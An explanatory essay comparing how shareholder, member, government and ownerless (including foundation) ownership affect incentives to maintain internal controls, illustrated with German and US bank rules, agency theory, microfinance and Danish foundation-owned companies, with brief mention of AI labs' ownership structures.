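# Ownership structure and the incentive for internal control, from banks to AI labs

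## Internal control and the four kinds of ownership

Internal control is the set of rules, checks and audits an organisation uses to prevent and detect error, fraud and excessive risk-taking by its own people. Banks, hospitals, electricity companies and charities all have some version of it. Controls cost money, slow work down and sometimes embarrass the people who have the power to weaken them, so they achieve little unless someone wants them to work. Who wants them to work depends partly on who owns the organisation, and economists and lawyers have long disagreed about which kind of owner, if any, puts the most effort into internal control. The question has recently become relevant to frontier labs, the organisations that develop the most capable AI models, because some of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have ownership arrangements that few other companies share. Banks are an easier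 place to start because their controls are unusually detailed and they exist under every form of ownership.

### A loan that needs two votes

A loan officer at a medium-sized German bank who wants to lend to a local builder may know the builder well, may earn a bonus on new lending, and may have moved on by the time the loan goes bad. BaFin's *MaRisk* (2026), the German financial supervisor's circular on risk management for banks that the European Central Bank does not supervise directly, does not let that officer decide alone. It requires two approving votes for a loan of any real risk, one from the front office, which brings in the business, and one from the back office, which does not. The two departments report to different bosses all the way up to top management. The back-office employee need not repeat the front office's work, but must have access to all the important papers and judge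 whether the loan is defensible. If a committee decides, the bank's voting rules must prevent the other members from outvoting the back office. If the two votes differ, the bank either refuses the loan or sends it to someone more senior.

The exceptions to the double vote reflect a trade-off between protection and expense. A bank may require only one vote on business it judges low-risk, usually standardised lending to ordinary customers. A very small bank, with average total assets of up to €1 billion, may drop the double vote if its top managers handle the riskier loans themselves. A managing director with personal lending authority may decide against the votes, provided the bank flags the decision in its risk report, so the check constrains directors less than junior lenders.

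American credit unions, which belong to their depositors, divide the job at a different point. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, no one at a federal credit union may pay out money on a loan that he or she approved as loan officer. In *Granting of Loan Approval Authority* (1996), a letter from their regulator, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), the agency's examiners added that one person should not have sole authority both to approve loans and to receive or record repayments. Someone with both powers could lend to a fictitious borrower and then make false entries to keep the account looking healthy. NCUA's list of the habits of well-run credit unions also includes requiring staff to take at least five consecutive days off each year, presumably because a fraud that needs daily attention is likely to surface when a colleague takes over the work.

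The split still applies when software approves the loan. According to CU Times' *NCUA Loan Officers Must Have Separate Duties* (2002), an NCUA lawyer told Ent Federal Credit Union that an employee who enters an application into automated underwriting software still counts as the loan officer. That employee therefore cannot release the money.

### The layers above the loan desk

Even if two people vote on each loan, a bank can lend to forty builders in the same town without noticing. It also needs people who watch the whole loan book, and others who check how well they do it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) describes the usual arrangement as three lines. The first line is the staff who serve customers and the people who support them. The second is specialists in risk, compliance or security, who monitor and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which examines how well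 the rest of the system works and makes no management decisions. Above them, the governing body, normally a board, decides how much risk the organisation should take.

The independence of each layer matters more than the number of layers. The IIA concedes that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whatever the organisation chart shows, because their advice feeds into management's decisions. Internal audit has a better claim to independence because the board hires and fires its head, approves its plan and budget, and can meet the head without managers present. BaFin also requires management to tell the chair of the supervisory board at once about serious audit findings against a member of management. If management fails to do so, or takes no proper action, internal audit must tell the chair itself.

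Supervision means making sure that controls exist and that people use them. Each layer of an organization helps supervise the layer below, and in a company with owners, the owners are the last layer. Credit unions show this unusually clearly because the U.S. Code has a procedure for settling disputes among their leaders. Every federal credit union has a supervisory committee, which arranges a yearly audit and reports a summary of it to the members. NCUA bars employees from the committee and allows at most one director on it. The committee can suspend any officer or director by a unanimous vote, and the members must then meet seven to fourteen days later to decide the matter. The board can also suspend a committee member by a simple majority, and the members decide that dispute too.

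### What makes someone an owner

In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, the Yale legal scholar Henry Hansmann (2006) defines an owner as a person who has both the right to control the organisation and the right to its net earnings. The same person holds both rights because people who control a firm but cannot keep what it earns have little reason to make it earn much.

The second of those rights is a residual claim, a right to whatever is left after the organisation has paid everyone with a fixed claim. Suppose a bank takes in €50 million in a year and owes €45 million in interest, wages and other bills, so the residual is €5 million. If a fraud costs the bank €1 million, depositors and employees still receive what they are due, but the owners lose a fifth of the residual.

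Hansmann's test is formal, so a shareholder with a few hundred shares who never votes is still an owner, because they have the right to vote for directors. A nonprofit has no owner, because nobody has both the right to control it and the right to its profits. Its trustees or directors control it, and it may earn a surplus, but under the non-distribution constraint it may not pay that surplus to them. Nonprofits are usually set up this way deliberately. Hansmann gives the example of Oxfam, whose donors pay for food for famine victims in Africa but cannot see what their money bought. A firm with owners could deliver less and keep the difference.

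### Four forms

In the familiar case, shareholders own the company, as at General Motors. They elect the board and vote on mergers, and their votes and share of earnings are proportional to the capital they supply. Hansmann calls such a firm a capital cooperative, which makes it easier to compare with other cooperatives. Its members supply money in the way that a farm cooperative's members supply wheat.

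Ent, the Colorado credit union in the 2002 letter, belongs to its members, the people who save and borrow there. Each member has one vote, regardless of account size. A member who leaves withdraws their savings at face value but gets no share of the reserves the credit union has built up.

The example of government ownership in this section is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that runs dams and nuclear reactors and sells electricity across Tennessee and parts of the neighbouring states. The president nominates its directors and the Senate confirms them. Hansmann treats a government as a territorial consumer cooperative whose members are its residents, but he concedes in a footnote that municipalities fall somewhere between a cooperative and a nonprofit. TVA is closer to a nonprofit than a municipality is. A voter in Oregon is in some sense a part-owner of TVA, but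 can't sell that stake or draw money from it.

Norway has the clearest surviving examples of ownerless banks. Its first savings bank, Christiania Sparebank, opened in 1822. Savings banks of this kind began with gifts that carried no right to dividends, votes or liquidation proceeds. Because nobody was entitled to the profits, capital accumulated, and in 1840 the bank decided that any capital above one fifteenth of deposits could go to charity. According to *Assessments of Norwegian equity certificates as CET1-instruments*, a November 2025 letter from the industry body Finance Norway defending these arrangements to European regulators, Norway has just under 80 savings banks, of which slightly less than two-fifths are still wholly self-owned.

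Most of the others are hybrids. Since 1988 savings banks have been free to sell equity certificates, which resemble shares and pay a return. Certificate holders can fill only 20 to 40 per cent of the seats in the general meeting, even if they supplied nearly all the capital. In exchange, the ownerless capital partly shields them from losses.

| Form and example | Who chooses the board | Who bears losses | Can the claim be sold or redeemed? | Can an outsider take control? |
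|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder-owned (General Motors) | Shareholders, by number of shares | Shareholders up to the value of their stake, then creditors | Holders can sell it freely but cannot demand their capital back from the company | Yes, by buying enough shares |
| Member-owned (Ent) | Members, one vote each | The reserves built from members' business, then the deposit insurer and uninsured savers | Members can redeem savings at face value but cannot sell their membership | Not by purchase; an outsider would need the members' votes |
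| Government-owned (TVA) | Elected politicians | Customers through higher prices, and taxpayers if the government steps in | Neither; citizens have no personal stake to trade | Only through elections, or if politicians agree to sell |
| Ownerless (a self-owned Norwegian savings bank) | A general meeting of several stakeholder groups | The bank's own fund, then the deposit insurer and other creditors | Nobody holds a claim | Not by purchase; mergers need the bank's consent |

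These are legal forms, and the distinctions between them can become very blurred in practice. A firm's legal form shows who could control it, but is a weaker guide to whether anyone does. Policyholders formally own America's mutual life insurers, but they are so scattered that Hansmann considers most of these companies to have been nonprofits in effect from the start, with boards that choose their own successors. He makes nearly the same point about General Motors during long periods when its shareholders were dispersed and a takeover was unlikely.

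### Who gains when a control works

These organisations differ in who gains when a control works and in whether those people can make it work. In the builder example, suppose the back office stops a loan that would have lost €1 million. If the bank has shareholders, they gain that million, before tax. Somebody with one ten-thousandth of the shares gains €100 and can do almost nothing to keep the back office honest, while a founder with half the shares gains €500,000 and can probably replace the board. At a credit union the reserves are larger, and members may eventually get slightly better interest rates. In a state bank the gain goes to the treasury and, in tiny shares, to taxpayers. A self-owned Norwegian bank adds the money to its own fund and may give a local sports club a bigger donation one year, though the club has no right to one and no say in how the bank lends. The directors and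 the head of audit, who are best placed to insist on the second vote, may have no claim on the million. Economists who rank the four forms mostly compare how well each gives the gain and the power to the same people.

So far the money at risk has been the bank's own, but many controls protect customers or the public. Hansmann mentions nursing homes, where sedating elderly residents makes them cheaper to look after. A home might require a second nurse to approve every sedative and an auditor to read the log. On paper, this resembles the German loan procedure, but when the second nurse refuses, the home has to pay for more staff and the resident benefits. The rule prevents outside harm, a loss that falls on customers or the public rather than on the organisation that caused it. An owner's residual claim gives no direct reason to want such a rule, and may give a reason to want it removed. Fines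 and lawsuits can turn part of the harm into a loss for the home, to the extent that someone discovers the harm and the home can pay.

Some controls protect both a firm's owners and outsiders. The Basel Committee's *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998), guidance from an international group of bank supervisors, justifies internal control as necessary both for the prudent running of each bank and for the stability of the financial system. Requiring two votes to approve a loan protects shareholders first. But if enough bad loans are approved to make the bank fail, shareholders lose only what they invested, and creditors, insurers and other banks bear the remaining losses.

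Which losses fall on the owners also depends on who the owners are. An early American life insurer with shareholders could put its customers' premiums into very risky ventures, or pay them out as dividends, and leave the policyholders with the loss if it failed. According to Hansmann, only companies owned by their policyholders managed to sell whole-life policies in the United States before states began to regulate insurers' reserves in the middle of the nineteenth century. In those companies, a loss to customers was also a loss to the owners. Customer ownership doesn't protect people who aren't customers, such as a household downwind of a power station that sells its electricity elsewhere.

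## The case for owners with their own money at stake

A bank can hire someone to check its loan officers' work, but the checker is also an employee, and checking is dull work that makes enemies. Hiring a second person to check the first creates the same problem again. The case for owners is that the chain of checkers has to end somewhere, and that it ends best with someone who loses their own money when the checking is poor.

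### Who monitors the monitor

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave this argument its standard form in 1972. They wanted to explain why firms exist, and they began with team production, in which several people work together and it is hard to measure how much each contributed. If four dockers load a truck, the weight of the cargo shows how much the team did but not how much each docker did. A docker who takes a rest enjoys all of it but bears only part of the lost output. So all four slack, although each would prefer a team in which nobody did.

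It can therefore be worthwhile to have one person specialise in watching the others. Alchian and Demsetz argue that nobody needs to watch this monitor, provided the monitor keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else. The dockers get a fixed wage, so the monitor keeps every dollar saved by preventing slacking. The monitor also needs the power to hire, dismiss and renegotiate with one worker without breaking up the team. Hansmann similarly defines an owner as someone who has both control of the firm and a right to its profit. Alchian and Demsetz add the right to sell the position, which gives the monitor a reason to fix problems even when the gains will come only after the monitor has left.

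They also saw that this works badly when watching people work reveals little about how well they do it. A foreman can see whether a docker is lifting, but watching a lawyer at a desk reveals little about the quality of the case, and checking it properly would mean preparing it again. For that kind of work they expected looser supervision and small partnerships, whose members share the profits and monitor one another. Bank lending probably falls in between, since BaFin's rules assume that a back-office employee can judge a loan without redoing the front office's work.

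### What it costs to have someone else run things

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, thought the emphasis on teams too narrow, because the same problem comes up whenever one person makes decisions on another's behalf. They open with Adam Smith's complaint that directors who manage other people's money will not watch it with the "anxious vigilance" of partners watching their own. They divide the resulting agency cost into three parts. Owners spend money on monitoring, which includes budgets and operating rules as well as inspection. Managers spend money on bonding, which means guaranteeing that they will not harm the owners or will compensate them if they do. The residual loss is the value owners still lose because managers' decisions differ from those that would serve the owners best.

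Most internal control counts as monitoring in this scheme, and more of it is worth buying only while it lowers the sum of the three parts. An extra €100,000 spent on audit lowers a bank's agency costs if it prevents €300,000 of losses, but a further €100,000 that prevents only €40,000 raises them. Even an owner with everything at stake would not spend the second €100,000, so the theory predicts that owners will want only the controls that save more than they cost, which may be fewer than a regulator would like.

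The theory also explains why managers might ask for controls on themselves. A founder who owns a whole company and spends $100,000 of its money on a needlessly grand office loses $100,000. Once the founder has sold 40% of the shares, the same office costs the founder $60,000 and the new shareholders $40,000. Buyers who expect such spending will offer less for the shares, so the founder receives less from the sale. An independent auditor who reassures the buyers may therefore be worth more to the founder than the fee, which is roughly how Jensen and Meckling explain why managers hire auditors when no law requires it. A self-owned savings bank has no shares to sell, so its directors never face that discount, although lenders and donors may insist on an audit for similar reasons.

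### From the theory to a ranking

These premises give a ranking of the four forms of ownership. Shareholders come first because their claim is in money and one person can buy a large stake and later sell it. Members come second because they share in the gains from good controls but cannot build up a large stake or sell it. Governments come third because a minister can often replace the board but is handling other people's money. Ownerless institutions come last because nobody there has a claim.

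Only the first step of this ranking appears plainly in the founding papers. Alchian and Demsetz predicted more slacking in nonprofit and mutual organisations than in companies with saleable shares, but they grouped colleges, churches, country clubs, mutual savings banks and cooperatives together without ranking them. Their survey of types of firm has no entry for state-owned companies. The closest case is Yugoslavia, where all of a firm's workers shared the profits and a workers' committee could recommend that the state end a manager's contract. Alchian and Demsetz guessed that the committee had this right because sharing the profits so widely left the manager too little reason to work hard. Jensen and Meckling observed that agency problems also exist in mutuals, cooperatives and public authorities, but they analysed only corporations.

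The argument became practical advice in microfinance, the supply of small loans and savings accounts to poor people. Nonprofits and cooperatives did most of this lending, much of it with donors' money, and donors had to decide whether to push them to become companies. *The Cost of Ownership in Microfinance Organizations* (Mersland, 2009) reports that policy papers generally recommended shareholder ownership and that about 43 nonprofit lenders converted between 1992 and 2006.

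One of the earliest papers on Mersland's list is a 1994 book chapter by Rodrigo Chaves and Claudio Gonzalez-Vega, which Mersland cites as favouring shareholder firms. That preference leaves the order of the other three forms open. Two earlier versions of the work were more cautious about institutional form, at least in their summaries, neither of which ranks types of owner. The abstract of *Principles of Regulation and Prudential Supervision* (1992) distinguishes internal control from regulation and from supervision by outsiders, and proposes rules for regulators, such as keeping costs low and treating competitors alike. The summary of the 1993 version, *Should Principles of Regulation and Prudential Supervision be Different for Microenterprise Finance*, concludes that no standard set of rules can be best because microfinance organisations differ so much in design.

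Rock, Otero and Saltzman (1998) give the fullest treatment of all four forms in *Principles and Practices of Microfinance Governance*, a guide from the microfinance network ACCION International. The guide offers considerable support for owners with money at stake. They write that directors who have put a large part of their own wealth into an institution will usually be "very alert" to its performance, and that private investors look harder for early signs of trouble if the sum is significant to them, whatever its absolute size. They blame the collapse of Corposol, a Colombian nonprofit, partly on the concentration of power in an incompetent executive, and note that an executive with no money in an institution can more easily walk away from it. They judge government-owned lenders to the poor a historical failure, except for Bank Rakyat Indonesia.

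Yet Rock and colleagues decline to rank the forms. They say that directors with no money invested can be just as attentive if they believe strongly in the mission, and they list successful nonprofits in Bolivia, Kenya, Bangladesh and elsewhere. They also find a structural weakness in each form. In commercial banks, for example, microfinance may be such a small part of the business that nobody on the board looks after it.

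Donors gave private owners their clearest endorsement when the 29 agencies belonging to CGAP, a microfinance policy body, formally adopted *Guiding Principles on Regulation and Supervision of Microfinance* (Christen, Lyman and Rosenberg, 2003). It says that profit-seeking private owners tend on average to watch management more carefully than the representatives of donors and social investors do, because the representatives are usually not risking their own money. The donors' admission about their own representatives deserves some weight, although the document appeals to general experience and gives no figures on this point. It also says that members of a large cooperative may be no better placed to supervise its managers than depositors in an ordinary bank.

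Mersland comes closest to a systematic comparison. He argues that shareholder firms have lower costs of monitoring managers than cooperatives or nonprofits, mainly because most microfinance companies have few owners. He also thinks cooperatives and nonprofits have less incentive to exploit customers, and concludes that a mixture of forms would probably serve customers best. He leaves out governments and generally doesn't compare cooperatives with nonprofits, so the full four-way ranking is an inference from the theory of residual claims. The microfinance literature supports parts of that ranking, chiefly the advantage of private owners over donors' representatives and the weakness of large cooperatives.

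### A $20 million saving that nobody pays for

Suppose good supervision of a large bank costs $1 million a year and prevents $20 million of losses. The supervision is worth having, but whether any one person would pay for it alone depends on how much of the $20 million saving goes to that person.

| Person | Share of the saving | Gain per year | Would pay the $1 million alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
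| Shareholder with 10% | 10% | $2 million | Yes |
| Shareholder with 0.01% | 0.01% | $2,000 | No |
| One of 50,000 equal members | 0.002% | $400 | No |
| One of 10 million taxpayers | 0.00001% | $2 | No |
| Trustee of an ownerless bank | None | $0 | No |

Paying for supervision benefits a shareholder only if their stake is larger than the cost divided by the saving, which here is $1 million divided by $20 million, or 5%. A shareholder with 4% would gain only $800,000, so they would not pay the $1 million. A shareholder with 10% would pay and make a net gain of $1 million, while the other owners would gain $18 million without paying anything. Those other owners are free-riding, which means they leave supervision to someone else because their own share of the benefit is too small to cover the cost.

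In practice the bank would pay for its own auditors. The 0.01% shareholder's part of the bill would be only $100, so they would vote for the audit. But the bank won't pay an owner to find out which controls are missing, or to organise votes against a board that likes things as they are. If that takes $50,000 in time and legal fees, the 10% shareholder will still do it and the 0.01% shareholder won't.

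The ranking holds on these numbers, but it depends mostly on the number of owners. A cooperative of fifteen equal members would put each of them above the 5% threshold, while a company with a million equal shareholders would leave each of them with $20. Mersland cites a study of 147 of Uganda's largest savings and credit cooperatives, which had an average of only 640 members. Those members are also below the threshold, but each has a much larger share than the small shareholder in the table. The bottom two places are nearly tied, because no one will read a state bank's accounts for two dollars a year, and the minister who could act on those accounts gains as little personally as the trustee does.

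Most large companies therefore don't have the kind of owner that the theory needs. In *Needed mechanisms of corporate governance and finance in Eastern-Europe*, Frydman, Phelps and colleagues (1993) pointed out to countries privatising after communism that, except in the smallest firms, owners in capitalist economies seldom run their enterprises and must rely on imperfect mechanisms of control. Alchian and Demsetz themselves suggested in a long footnote that shareholders may simply be the more optimistic of a firm's investors, and that the residual claim does not generally make them better monitors. They had noticed that non-voting shares sold for almost the same price as voting shares, even during some fights for control, though they called this evidence casual.

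### How scattered shareholders get a supervisor

A company can fix the problem if someone acquires a large stake. The 10% shareholder in the table has a reason to study the bank and enough votes to make the board listen. The other three forms don't allow such a stake, and Norway's hybrid savings banks limit the influence it can give its holder.

But it matters whose money is in the large stake. Pension funds and other institutions own big blocks of many companies. According to Saylor Academy's textbook *Corporate Governance*, they held large positions in Enron, Tyco, Global Crossing and WorldCom but failed to protect their own investors from misconduct there. One reason may be that the managers of these institutions are also handling other people's money and receive little of any gain. If a fund owns 10% of the bank and charges its clients 0.5% of their assets each year, a $2 million gain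 for the clients brings the fund's managers $10,000 a year in fees.

If investors value the bank's shares at ten times its yearly profit, and good supervision adds a lasting $19 million to that profit after its own cost, the shares become worth about $190 million more as soon as investors believe in the improvement. An owner who plans to sell next year therefore has a reason to want controls that will pay off over ten years. A falling share price can also warn people who have never seen the accounts. None of the other three forms, in its pure version, has a share price, but credit union members can still put some pressure on managers by threatening to leave. Rock and colleagues report the view of two credit union specialists that members who mainly save hold managers to account better than members who mainly borrow, partly because savers can withdraw their deposits.

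If poor supervision has depressed a company's share price, an outsider can buy control, replace the managers, install the missing controls and keep much of the gain. Such a takeover can succeed even if no small shareholder has done any research. Alchian and Demsetz thought that how widely votes are scattered on an ordinary day matters less than how likely they are to come together when managers perform badly, through share purchases or a campaign for shareholders' votes.

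Takeovers also have a free-riding problem. A small shareholder who expects a bid to succeed and the price to rise by $20 a share has no reason to sell for a $5 premium, and if everyone holds out, the bidder makes nothing. Bidders can partly solve this by quietly buying shares before they announce the bid, but their expected gain must also cover lawyers, bankers and the risk of failure. So the threat of a takeover probably deters gross mismanagement better than it deters slight understaffing in the audit department. Someone who campaigns to replace a cooperative's board or a government minister cannot buy a larger share of the benefits beforehand, as a bidder can.

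The last remedy is to give the managers an ownership stake. A chief executive who owns 1% of the bank gains $190,000 a year from supervision that saves a net $19 million and, unlike the small shareholder, can order it. Cooperatives and state companies can tie bonuses to profits or bad loans, but not to a share price, because they have none. Nonprofits are even more limited in the bonuses they can pay because of the non-distribution constraint.

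### When the share price rewards silence

Managers paid in shares have a reason to want a high share price, whether or not the accounts behind it are accurate. Suppose the same chief executive may sell the 1% stake in six months, and internal audit has just found $20 million of unreported losses in the loan book. If the bank announces them, the stake loses at least $200,000, and more if investors suspect other losses. If the executive keeps them quiet until after the sale, the buyer bears the loss. The stake gave the executive a reason to favour controls that prevent losses, but it is now a reason to weaken those that reveal them. Internal audit is most at risk because its work is mostly to reveal losses.

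People who favour share-based pay can answer that the problem is timing. An executive who must keep the shares for five years gains nothing by hiding a hole in the accounts that is likely to be discovered within three, and the hole may grow in the meantime. The company can also reserve the right to take back bonuses based on false figures. A large shareholder who means to stay has good reason to insist on both terms. This seems a good answer for bad loans, which tend to show up within a few years. It is much weaker when a lax control slightly raises the yearly chance of a rare disaster, because most executives will have sold their shares and retired before the disaster happens.

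Better timing also leaves a separate problem in banks unsolved. Mersland warns that tying managers' pay too closely to the owners' interests can lead managers to take more risk at depositors' expense, which is what the owners want, since limited liability spares them part of the loss.

A firm can take back a bonus only if someone discovers that the figures were false, and even owners with their own money in the business may not be the right people to discover it. Rock and colleagues describe Citi Savings and Loans in Ghana, which three private investors founded, managed and directed. The three had about as much at stake as the theory could require, but the institution decided that a board of insiders would not satisfy banking regulators or potential donors, so it looked for investors who could also serve as outside directors. Independent directors often own little or nothing of the companies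 they oversee, but Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued in 1983 that they could still supervise managers well.

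## The case that boards and rules can do the work of owners

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) sought to explain why large companies, mutual insurers, universities and charities survive even though the people who run them bear little of the cost of their mistakes. If good supervision required someone with money at stake, these organisations should have lost out to firms run by their owners. Fama and Jensen concluded that the organisations survive partly because they divide each important decision among several people, so that nobody has sole power both to make it and to judge it.

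### Four steps in a decision

They split every decision into four steps. Initiation is proposing how to use the organisation's resources, ratification is choosing which proposals go ahead, implementation is carrying them out, and monitoring is measuring the performance of the people involved and rewarding them for it. When a German bank lends to a builder, the front office proposes the loan, the back office's vote helps to ratify it, staff pay out the money, and internal audit may later examine the file.

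In most organisations, the people who propose a decision also carry it out, because they know most about it. Fama and Jensen call these two steps decision management. They call ratification and monitoring decision control, and their main prediction is that organisations will give decision control to different people wherever the managers do not bear the losses. A shopkeeper who orders too much stock loses her own money, so nobody else needs to approve the order. A salaried manager who makes the same mistake loses very little, so somebody else must be able to refuse the order and check afterwards what happened to the stock.

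Conversely, the theory predicts that if a few people both manage and control a firm, they will hold nearly all the residual claims, as partners in a small business do. This saves the expense of a separate checker, but the firm has to choose its managers partly for their wealth. Those managers also have much of their wealth in one business, which may make them avoid risks worth taking.

A large organisation can't easily work like this because the knowledge it needs is spread among its staff, so it has to separate proposing decisions from checking them. Fama and Jensen point to an auditors' rule that whoever bills customers should not receive or record their payments, which follows the same reasoning as NCUA's rule on loan approvals and repayments. Colleagues also notice things about one another that their superiors miss. The board at the top can dismiss the chief executive, set executives'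 pay and refuse major proposals.

None of these checkers needs a residual claim. The back-office employee only has to be free of the bonus that tempts the loan officer. Dividing up decisions explains how a board could stop a bad manager, but it explains less well why the board would bother. Fama and Jensen needed outside pressure to explain that.

### Savers who leave and donors who stay

They thought that in a company with tradable shares, the pressure comes from takeovers and from outside directors' concern for their careers. Most outside directors have senior jobs elsewhere, and a company that collapses or falls to a hostile bidder makes them look like poor judges of management. Because a bidder can step in, the company can safely have its own managers on the board and even let them nominate the outsiders. The other forms of ownership don't face takeover bids, so they need another source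 of pressure.

Savers and policyholders in a mutual can take their money out on demand, a right called redemption. If savers withdraw a tenth of a mutual bank's €100 million in deposits, its managers have €10 million less to run, whereas a company's managers still control all of its assets after shareholders sell a tenth of its shares. Fama and Jensen call such a withdrawal a partial takeover or liquidation, and each saver can make one without organising anyone else. They think redemption explains why mutuals get by with weak boards and uninterested members. One researcher they cite found that four depositors in total had attended the annual meetings of two American savings and loan associations in more than a decade.

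Some evidence suggests that depositors restrain spending. Mersland cites research by Hollis and Sweetman, who found that nineteenth-century Irish loan funds had higher salaries and other running costs when deposits supplied less of their funding. In his own figures for 2006, microfinance organisations that did not fund themselves from deposits had median operating costs of 25.5% of their loan portfolio, against 15.7% for those that relied on deposits most. But the second group was also nearly three times as large by assets, so economies of scale may explain much of the gap.

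But redemption is a poor substitute for internal control. Fama and Jensen concede that it offers little protection against fraud or theft, presumably because the money may be gone before savers find out, and they leave those problems to the board. Savers with deposit insurance have little reason to withdraw even once they know. And a credit union's reserves stay under the managers' control no matter how many members leave.

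Donors to a charity have no claim to redeem, but they can stop giving. Fama and Jensen observed that nonprofit boards have few voting managers and consist largely of substantial donors who serve without pay. Directors usually have an unspoken duty to keep giving money or time, which reassures other donors that the board takes its work seriously. Universities add formal rules, such as fixed terms for deans and presidents, so that each faces a review when the term ends.

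The only donor-funded nonprofit they knew of without such a board was the Roman Catholic Church. They suggested that its priests' vows partly make up for the lack of one, since a priest without a family has less reason to divert donations, and they predicted that a married clergy would need lay councils with power over money. The conjecture shows how far they were willing to stretch the idea that every surviving organisation must have some substitute for an owner. They identified no such substitute in government bodies such as TVA, because they analysed only private organisations. Their argument about donors is also of little help with nonprofits that live on fees or interest, such as Norway's self-owned savings banks.

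### When weak supervision is worth its price

Hansmann defends weakly supervised organisations on different grounds, by comparing two kinds of cost. The costs of ownership come from bearing risk, controlling managers and reaching decisions jointly. The costs of contracting are what people lose by dealing with a firm that someone else owns, for instance because it has a monopoly or because they cannot check what they are buying. For each group that might own the firm, he adds that group's costs of ownership to everyone else's costs of contracting with the firm. The best owner is the group with the lowest total.

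Suppose that a savings bank in 1820 could belong either to a few investors or to its savers, with these yearly costs:

| Owners | Cost of ownership, including poor supervision | Cost of contracting with savers | Cost of contracting with investors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few investors | $10,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $70,000 |
| The savers | $30,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $40,000 |

Investors supervise managers much better than savers do. But savers fear that investors will gamble with their deposits, so many stay away or demand high interest, and ownership by savers costs less overall. When savers are too scattered to be effective owners, a bank with no owner may be the answer. Hansmann thinks this is why nonprofit savings banks appeared in the United States in the early nineteenth century, before regulation gave savers a reason to trust other kinds of bank.

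Hansmann infers from patterns like this across many industries that the agency costs of delegating to managers are "distinctly secondary" in deciding who owns firms. Employees, for example, should usually be better than scattered shareholders at judging their own managers, yet they rarely own large companies. The inference depends on the assumption that inefficient forms disappear, which Hansmann himself doubts for nonprofits. His argument is also compatible with much of the opposing view, because it would still hold if organisations without strong owners supervised themselves rather badly, whereas Fama and Jensen think they can do it well.

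Mersland applies the method to microfinance and makes the concession explicit. He compares shareholder firms with cooperatives and nonprofits on eleven kinds of cost, five of them contracting costs. Cooperatives and nonprofits have the advantage on all five, although a cooperative has it with donors only if its members are poor. One of the five is the cost of being locked in to a lender. People who borrow as a group and guarantee each other's loans can move to a cheaper lender only if they all agree, and a lender with profit-seeking owners has more reason to exploit this.

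Four of the six ownership costs favour shareholder firms over both cooperatives and nonprofits: the costs of monitoring managers, managers' self-dealing, raising new capital and withdrawing capital that is no longer needed. The fifth, the cost of joint decision-making, favours shareholder firms over cooperatives, but Mersland could not say whether it favours shareholder firms or nonprofits. The sixth favours cooperatives and nonprofits, because owners who can withdraw their capital easily may also abandon poor customers.

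Mersland gives the direction of each difference but not its size, so counting the items doesn't show which form of ownership is better overall. But the two most relevant to internal control, monitoring and self-dealing, both favour shareholders. He reports that nonprofits struggle to find board members who will give the job enough time, and that some fill the seats with foreign donors, who may oversee managers better but cost more in travel and fees. He thinks a clear mission and managers who check one another help but cannot fully replace an owner.

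### Companies that belong to a foundation

The best evidence that large businesses can manage without profit-seeking owners comes from northern Europe, where nonprofit foundations control companies such as Bosch, Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. Typically the founder gives a foundation a controlling stake late in life and can never take it back. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies and 70% of its stock market by value. The OpenAI Foundation has a broadly similar position above OpenAI, and Anthropic has a trust that helps choose its directors.

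The founder picks the first foundation board, which then usually elects its own new members. Some charters, however, reserve a seat for a descendant of the founder, and the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation. The foundation board chooses the company's directors, in cooperation with any minority shareholders. It ratifies major mergers and share issues, and it typically wants a say in strategy and in the choice of chief executive. The two boards may have the same members or none in common. Foundation directors receive a fixed fee and no share options. Where the company is listed, the fee is about a third of what directors of listed companies earn.

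The foundation receives dividends like any other shareholder, and its charter determines what it may do with them. The charter of the Hempel Foundation, which owns a paint maker, is typical in putting the company first. The foundation must secure the business, and it may spend profits on cultural, scientific or charitable purposes only to the extent that it has done so. Danish law does not require a foundation to give anything to charity, and most charters let the board decide how much to give. So the directors of a profitable foundation have more to give away, and probably more prestige.

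A government agency, the Foundation Authority, checks whether the foundations obey the law and their charters (Thomsen 2018, *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*). It can demand information, send in an outside auditor or lawyer, and even replace a board, though it rarely does. It must approve changes to the charter and any extraordinary transaction that might endanger the foundation's purpose, but it cannot interfere in ordinary business decisions. The United States has been much less tolerant of foundation ownership. In 1969 Congress limited a private foundation and the people connected with it to 20% of a company's voting shares, partly because it feared that foundation managers would become so absorbed in the business that they neglected their charities. Agency theory raises the opposite concern, that they would neglect the business.

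### How well these companies perform

Thomsen reviewed the research and concluded that foundation-owned companies perform roughly as well as others. He had earlier found no significant difference in profitability or sales growth between the two groups among the 300 largest non-financial Danish companies from 1982 to 1992. Børsting and colleagues studied all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012 and found that, on a simple average, they earned less on their assets than other companies. Weighting by size reversed this result, because the large foundation-owned companies earned more than other large firms and accounted for most of the business. Foundation-owned companies also grew more slowly, by 4.8% a year against 6.7% for others.

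German investors seem to view foundation ownership less favorably. Achleitner and colleagues studied 52 announcements and found that share prices rose when foundations reduced their stakes, but did not fall significantly when foundations increased them.

Nearly all these comparisons are open to selection bias. Founders can give away only companies that have survived their careers, and those who choose a foundation may have built unusual companies in other ways. Firms also move into or out of foundation ownership so rarely that researchers seldom see the same firm under both arrangements. Kuhn and Thomsen compared the few firms that moved to foundation ownership with similar firms that did not, and found no significant effect on performance afterwards. This is better evidence than a comparison of averages, although it can't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

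Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, have since extended the comparison beyond northern Europe. They matched listed foundation-owned companies with family-owned and investor-owned ones of similar size in the same industry, and followed the 296 firms from 2001 to 2020. The foundation-owned companies earned higher returns on their assets and had higher market values relative to those assets. Their share prices also responded better when they announced acquisitions. That result is especially relevant to supervision, because an unrestrained chief executive may well overpay for other companies to run a bigger one.

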